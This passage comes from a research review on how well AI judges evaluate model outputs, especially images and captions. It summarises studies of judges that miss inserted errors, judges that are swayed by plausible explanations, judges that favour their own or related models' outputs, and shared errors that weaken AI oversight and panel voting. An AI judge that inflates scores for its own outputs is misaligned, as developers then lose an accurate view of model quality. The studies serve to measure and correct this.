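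A black image is an obvious cue that something is wrong, so reacting to one doesn't show that a judge uses the content of normal images. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found that four commercial judges changed their verdicts more often when given a blank image (77%) than a mismatched one (57%).

In their main, more precise test, they gave a judge a written solution with one false claim about a chart or picture, then edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. The score is the share of verdicts that changed after this edit minus the share that changed when they only re-encoded the image, so it is 0 for a judge that ignores images and 1 for one that always responds correctly.

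A judge may get a low score because it ignores images in general or because the edit didn't change what it took from this one. In a second test, Khanbayov and Kurban left the image unedited and measured how often the judge scored a correct solution above one with a false visual claim. On their two larger datasets, all nine judges did better on this test. For every 100 details that the typical judge could read in the original images, it registered only about 54 after editing.

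Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the model Lin and colleagues used to build their judge, gave the most extreme result. On 22 science questions, it preferred the correct solution every time but never changed its verdict after an edit. A pass-or-fail threshold accounts for part of this contrast, because it hid smaller changes in the model's scores on that dataset. The newest judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best on both tests, averaging 0.70 on the first and 87% on the second. Neither test reliably predicted how often a judge picked a visually wrong answer from several candidates, so the tests are more useful for diagnosing a judge than for choosing one.

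### How often judges miss inserted errors

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a benchmark that measures which errors judges miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 prompts about images, and Gemini 3 Pro Image generated pictures for 750 written prompts. The same models then altered the outputs to add errors, and human reviewers checked the alterations. For example, a dalmatian became a labrador, a 15% increase became 12%, a shadow pointed towards the light, and a sign read "COEFEE".

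This produced 4,089 altered outputs and 40 kinds of change. One of the 40 covers harmless changes such as paraphrases and accounts for 992 outputs, so 3,097 contain errors. Four judges, all at their highest reasoning setting, assessed them in several formats:

- **One output:** the judge scores the original and the altered version separately. It misses the error if the score stays the same.
- **Two outputs:** the judge compares the versions, once in each order. It misses the error unless it picks the original.
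- **With reference:** the judge scores the altered version with the original as a guide. It misses the error if it gives full marks.

A plain prompt asks for one overall judgement, while an "axes" prompt asks for separate judgements on qualities such as trustworthiness and completeness. The table shows the percentage of errors the judges missed.

| Output and format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
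|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: one output, plain | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Text: one output, axes | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Text: two outputs, plain | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Text: two outputs, axes | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Text: with reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| Images: one output, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Images: one output, axes | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
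| Images: two outputs, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Images: two outputs, axes | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Images: with reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

Single scores may be even less informative than these figures suggest, because the measure counts any change in the score, even an increase, as noticing the error. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4's scores for text changed after 56% of errors, but also after 52% of harmless changes. With axes, both figures were about 72%. GPT-5.4 may still have lowered its scores more often for errors, which this measure would not show. Much of the apparent benefit of axes in single scoring could come from having more scores that might change.

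Comparing two outputs is a fairer test, since guessing would miss at least half the errors. It is also easier than most real judging, because the two versions differ in one place, which shows the judge where to look, while answers written independently differ in many ways. The judges also tended to name a winner when there wasn't one. With axes, a harmless change left the verdict unaffected in only 11 to 22% of pairs. A model given preference training on such verdicts would learn from many arbitrary choices.

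When scoring one text at a time, the judges had the most trouble with wrong visual details and with cultural or contextual meaning. In generated images, they had the most trouble with physically implausible details, such as the misplaced shadow. Sometimes a judge described an error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. Counting these cases improved the results only slightly.

More reasoning did not reliably help. It reduced missed errors when judges scored single texts, but a medium setting worked best for single images. In comparisons, the low and medium settings generally beat the high one. On Lee and colleagues' test, reasoning usually made judges more reliable, so its value seems to depend on the task.

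Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rate in every comparison format. It also wrote the original answers and planned all the alterations, so familiarity with its own outputs may have helped. FOCUS may also contain few errors about details that Gemini cannot perceive, because Gemini would have had difficulty inserting them. The benchmark could therefore understate the kind of blind spot that a shared encoder creates.

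Other judges did poorly on *VIABLE* (2026), a separate test of inserted errors in assistance for visually impaired people. GPT-5.4 scored 52.6% on answers with one inserted error, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.9%. When an answer had two errors, they scored 20.6% and 15.0% for detecting both.

### Natural mistakes and plausible explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges mostly on natural mistakes instead of inserted ones. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations, and got 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then assessed each answer, first alone and then with an explanation that GPT-5.4 mini wrote to support it.

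| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, alone | Wrong answers accepted, with explanation | Right answers accepted, alone | Right answers accepted, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 32.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 61.5% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 95.2% |
| Average of 14 judges | 57.6% | 70.3% | 76.7% | 87.4% |

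Even without an explanation, the average judge accepted more than half the wrong answers. Explanations made most judges more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike. Cai and colleagues separated leniency from the ability to tell the two apart by using signal detection theory, which computes

*d*′ = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*)

*c* = [*z*(*w*) + *z*(*r*)] / 2

where *w* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, *r* is the share of right answers that it rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a more lenient judge. With explanations, *c* fell by about 0.4 on average, while *d*′ showed no clear change.

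Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, which hides the rise in false positives. At these average rates, a model that is right half the time would appear 67% accurate if it gave only answers and 79% accurate if it also explained them. Generic text that didn't support the answer didn't have this effect. Warning the judges, or telling them to solve the problem first, gave only limited protection that varied by model.

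These figures may understate how well the judges could do with more reasoning. Cai and colleagues had removed questions that GPT-5.4 failed with extended thinking, yet GPT-5.4 answered only 58.9% of the rest correctly in the judging experiment, where it probably used a lower reasoning setting.

### Whether better models have become better judges

Hu and colleagues tested several generations of models on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and their results are the clearest evidence of progress. GPT-4o averaged 59.7% over the benchmark's four tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year and a half later, averaged 76.3%. The next table also shows how often five judges agreed with people about pairs of generated images.

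| Judge | Average over four tasks | Images from the same model | Images from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.5% | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 70.4% | 79.7% |

The next version of Gemini did only slightly better on the one task with an available score. Wizwand's *Text-to-image preference evaluation on MM-RewardBench T2I 2* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1% on generated images, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method that automatically writes grading criteria for the judge, raised the score to 78.9%. It also raised GPT-5's score from 70.5% to 74.7%, so adding these criteria helped more than the newer version of Gemini did.

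Repeating the judgement helped much less. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, which added about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen3-VL. One would expect this if many of the errors come from consistently misreading the image.

Some biases also persisted in stronger models. In the reasoning task, answers could include sketches or edited images alongside the text. GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred an answer with an image over a text-only one, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between these two rates was still 17.9 points.

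Visual judging has generally improved as models have, but a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it judges. GPT-5.1 reacted less to a missing image than the older o3 did, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted more wrong answers than GPT-5.4 when the answers came without explanations. Hu and colleagues found that a model can produce images and text well but judge them poorly, or the reverse. None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra, which Han and colleagues used to judge generated images, so the best current judges are probably more accurate than these figures show.

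A self-training loop compares pairs of outputs from the same model, so scores on such pairs are the most relevant to self-judging. On generated images, all five judges in the table did 5 to 12 points worse on these pairs, and even Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with people on about three in ten of them. Outputs from one model tend to be closer in quality, so the judge has to find smaller differences.

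## Judges that prefer their own outputs

A self-training loop compares outputs from one model, but developers also use judges to compare different models, and a judge may then grade its own answers against another model's. If it ranks its own answers first, developers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether it is biased or wrote the best answers.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a text-only example in which Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time. Three other models, whose combined verdicts served as the standard of quality, picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself, although the 52.3% figure alone looks like mild self-preference bias.

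Comparing a judge's support for its own answers, or its model family's, with its support for other answers can be a badly misleading test of bias, because the result also depends on how good the answers are. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with text models from four families. Qwen 2.5 looked strongly biased, with a 16-point gap in favour of its own family, and Yi 1.5 looked neutral, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues then compared how much different judges supported the same answers. For both Qwen and Yi, the family's own judge gave its answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did.

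### Why a model might favour its own text

The usual explanation is that models give higher marks to text they find probable. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. For a text of *n* words or word pieces *w*₁ to *wₙ*,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | everything before *wᵢ*) )

A model generates text by choosing likely continuations, so it usually assigns low perplexity to its own output. If it also gives higher scores to more probable text, it will favour its own answers even if it cannot identify them as its own.

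Two text-only papers support this explanation. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than human experts did. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most models gave higher marks to lower-perplexity answers, whether or not the answers were their own.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token roughly twice the probability when the text came from a model in their own family. Accounting for this reduced the statistical effect of shared family by 61%. They do not conclude that higher probability causes 61% of the effect, because some other quality, such as clear writing, could make a text both more probable and better.

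Familiarity probably explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs at similar perplexity. For the most familiar quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) was 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on medical questions. Self-preference was also stronger when judges recognised an output as their own.

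### How Philautia-Eval separates bias from quality

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of self-preference in visual judges. Its method is called Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

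Raw averages are hard to compare because some judges are much more generous than others. DeepSeek-VL2's average mark was 0.819 out of 1, while Molmo's was 0.490. Some models also write better captions. Philautia-Eval removes these two differences in turn. If *sᵢⱼ* is the average mark that judge *j* gives to captions by model *i*, then

*uᵢⱼ* = (*sᵢⱼ* − average of judge *j*'s marks) / standard deviation of judge *j*'s marks

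*vᵢⱼ* = (*uᵢⱼ* − average of *u* for model *i*'s captions) / standard deviation of *u* for model *i*'s captions

The first step puts strict and generous judges on one scale. The second measures how a judge's score for a model's captions differs from the other judges' scores for the same captions. In the made-up example below, each cell gives the raw mark out of 100, then *u*, then *v*. The bold figures are the models' final scores for their own captions.

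| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 → 1.22 → **0.37** | 90 → 0.71 → −1.37 | 70 → 1.41 → 1.00 |
| Model B | 70 → 0 → 0 | 90 → 0.71 → **1.22** | 40 → −0.71 → −1.22 |
| Model C | 60 → −1.22 → −0.37 | 60 → −1.41 → −1.00 | 40 → −0.71 → **1.37** |

Judge A gives its own captions its highest mark, but the other judges also rate them highly, so its final self-preference score is only 0.37. Judge C gives its own captions its joint lowest mark but still places them higher on its scale than the other judges do on theirs, and its self-preference score is the highest of the three.

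The method treats the judges' average view as a fair measure of quality, which could be unfair to a model with unusually good vision. If the model correctly describes a detail that the other judges can't make out, they may mark the caption down, and its accurate mark for its own work will look like favouritism.

### What the twelve models did

All twelve models had positive scores for their own captions, with and without references. With references, the lowest scores were 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.55 for GPT-4o, and the highest was 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

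With twelve judges, the highest possible score is √11, or about 3.32, which a model would reach if the other eleven agreed exactly and it alone disagreed. InternVL's 3.02 is close to that maximum. The squares of the twelve scores for any model's captions add up to 12, and 3.02² is 9.1, so InternVL's own rating accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the judges' ratings of its captions. But the second step divides by the size of the disagreement, so the score doesn't measure how many marks InternVL added. A judge that differs slightly from eleven judges in near-perfect agreement can score as high as one that differs by much more.

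A model's self-preference score also depends on which other models are judging. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions extremely low (−3.25), which increased the spread and made Qwen's preference for its own captions look small. Removing LLaVA-1.5 from the judges raised Qwen's score from 0.49 to 0.93.

In one example of this bias, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most of the judges scored the caption below their average, but Gemini gave it full marks, 0.239 above its own average.

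Human-written references did not reliably reduce self-preference. With references, scores were lower for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-OneVision, but higher for Gemini (2.64, compared with 1.84 without), Molmo, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT.

### Favouring relatives

Some models also favoured captions by related models. Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision all use language models from the Qwen family. Of the twelve scores they gave to one another's captions, nine were positive, the second-highest count among all 495 groups of four. One would expect fewer by chance, because the scores for each model's captions add up to zero and the score it gives its own captions is positive, so the other scores must average below zero.

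LLaVA-1.5 favoured captions by two later models in its family, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). Koyama and colleagues suggest that reused components and training data explain this. LLaVA-NeXT reused LLaVA-1.5's adapter and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model.

That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary these factors separately. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other's outputs, though they come from different developers. Their training data may overlap, but neither developer has disclosed enough to check. Having different developers is therefore only weak evidence that a judge is unrelated to the model it grades.

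### Averaging several judges

Koyama and colleagues also combined five of the models into one judge, called Pomms. The table shows scores without reference captions. Its second column gives each model's score for its own captions, and the third gives the combined judge's score for those captions.

| Captions by | The model itself | Combined judge | Model is part of the combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|
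| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 0.34 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 0.18 | No |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.26 | 0.11 | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | −0.18 | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.67 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | −0.33 | No |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | 0.14 | No |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 0.01 | Yes |
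| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | −0.26 | No |

The average fell from 1.46 to 0.06, although the combined judge clearly disfavoured LLaVA-OneVision. Part of this improvement arises because the score measures distance from the average judge, and a combination of judges is usually close to that average. A preference shared by all twelve judges would not show up in the score.

Agreement with human ratings is a more independent test, and the combined judge did about as well on it as GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.564 on one set of captions, compared with 0.561 for GPT-4o, and 0.590 on another, compared with 0.615 for GPT-4o. Koyama and colleagues set the combined judge's weights using 26,382 human-rated captions, so this remedy still requires human labels.

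### Two ways to control for quality in text

Chen and colleagues subtract an outside estimate of quality. Their score is

bias = share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the reference judges pick it

The reference judges were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a check on 100 pairs, their majority verdict matched human choices 74% of the time, so the reference standard contains substantial error.

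Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, published in April 2026, instead look for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders:

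bias = share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times − share in which it picks a designated third-party answer both times

The second term comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers less often than the designated ones, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias.

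The subtraction probably doesn't fully remove general preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a judge prefers bulleted lists and writes many of them. In pairs of other models' answers, the designated answer sometimes has the list and sometimes doesn't, so the preference averages out, but in pairs that include the judge's own answers, it keeps favouring the judge. This would look like self-preference even if the judge favoured lists equally no matter who wrote them. Comparing several judges on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, would show whether they all share this preference.

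The proposed remedies also differ. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B. They also fine-tuned the base versions of these two models on the same conversations, which resulted in biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that the developers had fine-tuned separately. But training models on the same data may also teach them the same mistakes.

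Yang and colleagues reduced judges' bias toward their own outputs by changing only the prompt. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen most often won. Bias fell by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, but LongCat's 69.9% drop raised that average, and the other three averaged less than 20%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first was less dependable and sometimes increased the bias.

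### Bias or guessing?

Chen and colleagues found that bias fell with model size, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Yang and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between a model's ability and its bias. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 with the same number of parameters had biases of 22.6 and 2.4 points. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no bias, but only because its verdicts were close to random. When one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer 51% of the time.

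Guessing can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a small model's answers are better than a larger model's 5% of the time. If the small model can't tell which answers are better and guesses, it will pick its own 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues' formula would then give it a bias of 45 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how much probability the judge gave to its own answer being better. They then repeated the measurement with the judge's answer replaced by another model's losing answer to the same question, and counted only the difference as self-preference. When they applied this control to the answers that Chen and colleagues had released, the trend with model size reversed.

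| Judge | Probability given to its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model performed close to chance regardless of who had written the losing answer. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but more than half of the probability it gave to its own worse answers came from self-preference. It is still the better judge here, but it would also benefit more from a remedy aimed at bias.

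Across 16 models and nine text datasets, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. This is the best evidence that the earlier literature overstated the problem. But the control could also remove some real self-preference. If some of the substitute answers came from models in the judge's own family, the judge might favour those too, which would shrink the difference. Nobody has yet applied the control to Koyama and colleagues' caption scores. Guessing alone probably doesn't explain those scores, since it would not lead a judge to rate its own captions above other models' on average.

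### A judge from the same family in a working system

Some recent tests found little or no favouritism. *Mind the Gap: A Deployed Multi-Agent System for Documentation Maintenance* (Masoero, 2026) describes an Amazon system that drafts replies to support requests. Three judges from other model families compared 192 of its replies with those of human engineers. A fourth judge, from the same family as the system's model, graded them separately to check for bias.

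The same-family judge was harsher in two of the three tests. Of the factual claims it could check against the engineer's reply, it marked 63% as correct, compared with 81% for the majority of the other judges. It preferred the system's reply to the engineer's in 106 cases, compared with 150 for the majority. In the third test, it preferred the system's revised answer to its earlier one in 30 of 35 cases, compared with 25 for the majority. But the system wrote both answers in that test, so a preference for the system's text would not favour either.

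These results count against the idea that a judge will always inflate marks for a model from its own family. They don't rule out a family preference in this judge, because it may be stricter with every model. Checking that would require its marks for replies by unrelated models, and the test filled in only one row of the made-up table. It is also unclear which judge was right, because the majority verdicts agreed only modestly with a human check on correctness and usefulness.

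*CAREBench* (2026), a text benchmark about child safety, also found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. None met the study's criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the coach's training data. However, the data was synthetic and no dental expert graded the replies. The study also only failed to detect a bias, which is weaker evidence than showing that any bias is negligible.

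### When changing the judge is enough

Changing the judge is enough when the old judge's errors come mainly from a preference for its own text and the new judge doesn't share that preference. This is most likely when the new judge is ranking different models and is unrelated to all of them. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a judge from the same family as a model raised that model's score by an average of 6.7 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models at the top of a popular leaderboard.

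A developer can check for self-preference by having the old and new judges score the same answers, including some from models unrelated to either. If the judges disagree mainly about the old judge's own answers, self-preference is a likely cause, and replacing the judge should remove most of it. If they disagree equally about every model's answers, one is probably stricter or less accurate, and the developer needs human labels or known answers to find out which. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures each judge's preference for a related model against both human labels and six control judges.

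In a self-training loop, both answers come from the same model, so the judge can't favour its own outputs over another model's, but it can still favour the answer to which it assigns a higher probability. A judge from another model family may correct this bias when the preferred wording is specific to one model, but it is unlikely to catch mistakes that both models make.

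## Judges that make the same mistakes as the models they grade

An impartial judge can still approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. For example, a judge that mistakes a reflection for reading glasses will accept a caption that mentions them, whichever model wrote it, so removing self-preference bias would not help. The problem depends on how much the judge's mistakes overlap with those of the model it grades, which can't be determined from the two models' accuracy.

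Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. In the table, the plain figures are for a pair with unrelated errors, and the bold figures are for a pair that makes mostly the same errors.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 64 / **76** | 16 / **4** |
| A wrong | 16 / **4** | 4 / **16** |

Suppose model B grades model A's answers and misses a mistake only when B would get the question wrong itself. If A makes 20 mistakes and the two models' errors are unrelated, B might get four of those questions wrong and catch the other 16 mistakes, but if their errors overlap so much that B gets 16 wrong, it catches only four. When a model judges its own answers, the overlap is likely to be large unless it checks them with knowledge it didn't use to answer.

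Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two judges both accept:

share accepted by both = *f*₁*f*₂ + *ρ* √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)) √(*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the judges' false-positive rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5% and uncorrelated errors (*ρ* = 0), 0.5% of false claims get past both judges. If the weaker judge accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

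### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two models can fail the same question in different ways. A judge that expects a different wrong answer at least has a reason to reject the one it sees. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure that takes this into account. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

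CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, the two kinds of agreement are

observed = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)

expected = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*m* − 1)

where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the models give to option *o*, the sum runs over a question's *m* options, and *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Higher values mean more similar mistakes, up to a maximum of 1.

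If every question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them, expected agreement for the pair with 16 shared errors is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If the models pick the same wrong option every time they both fail, they agree on 92 of the 100 questions and CAPA is 0.77. If they always pick different wrong options, they agree on 76 and CAPA is 0.31. Error consistency, an older measure, is 0.75 in both cases because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

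### Similar models get higher marks

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether text judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam-style questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-form answers. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing a reference solution.

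Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because more accurate models also resembled the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

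Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, and call it affinity bias. But a judge with no such preference could produce the same pattern. These judges graded without outside information, so they would tend to accept wrong answers that matched their own errors, and similar models give more of those. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, which call for different remedies. Rewriting answers in a neutral style might reduce a preference for familiar text, but it wouldn't correct errors that the judge and the model share.

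### What a weaker model can teach a stronger one

Overlap also affects what a model can learn from another model's labels. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels the data used to train a larger one. Goel and colleagues tested this on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of text models. The small models had one to three billion parameters, and the larger ones had seven to nine billion.

The students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the supervisors, already fine-tuned for each task, averaged 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students averaged 82.5%, surpassing the supervisors. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity itself seems to matter, but less than it first appeared.

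To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the students on correct answers, which raised their accuracy to 86.3%. On test questions that these students got wrong but the supervisor got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels scored 42.2%, so the weaker model had passed on something that the stronger one lacked. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the students trained on correct answers got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels scored 71.9%, so they had not simply copied the supervisor's mistakes.

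This is encouraging for using weaker judges, but the supervisors had learned each task from correct answers. A self-judge has no correct answers to learn from, and it starts out about as similar to the graded model as a judge can be.

### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 text models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to other developers' models in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

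In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection. They used answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, plus ratings of job applicants by 20 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choice, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

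Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. Among the closest matches, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B matched on 97%. The vision model was built on the related text model and evidently kept its mistakes.

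Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the trend. If a key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and be marked as making the same mistake. As a model's real errors become rarer, these cases make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues also graded models' answers against a judge's own answers instead of the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. In the table's examples, A is 80% accurate. B marks A as 92% accurate if they share 16 errors and always choose the same wrong option, but as 65% accurate if their errors are unrelated and they choose the same wrong answer only once. A judge that reads the answer before deciding may do better, because a good argument can change its verdict.

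Studies from 2026 show that newer models still share errors, but they don't establish whether the overlap is growing. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) comes closest to comparing generations. When researchers replaced OpenAI and Google models with newer versions, the correlation between the two companies' results in the main test rose from 0.91 to 0.92. But the models were measuring properties of a text, such as how evasive its language is, and they can agree because both are right.

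In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often try to cancel out individual judges' mistakes by having several judges vote. The classic justification is the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far this applies to text judges, using nine models from seven families.

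In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

To see what this correlation costs, suppose each judge's error has variance *v* and every pair of judges has correlation *φ*. The average error of *k* judges then has variance *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]/*k*. For *n* independent judges it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

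*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges with the same correlation provide 1.95. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*φ*, so no number of judges with this correlation would provide more than about 2.6 independent votes.

Kohli also simulated a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns on easy, medium and hard items. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. When the real judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with over 99.9% expected if they were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from the simulation.

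The next table adds two similar language tasks and RewardBench, the test that asks judges to pick the better of two answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Expected if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
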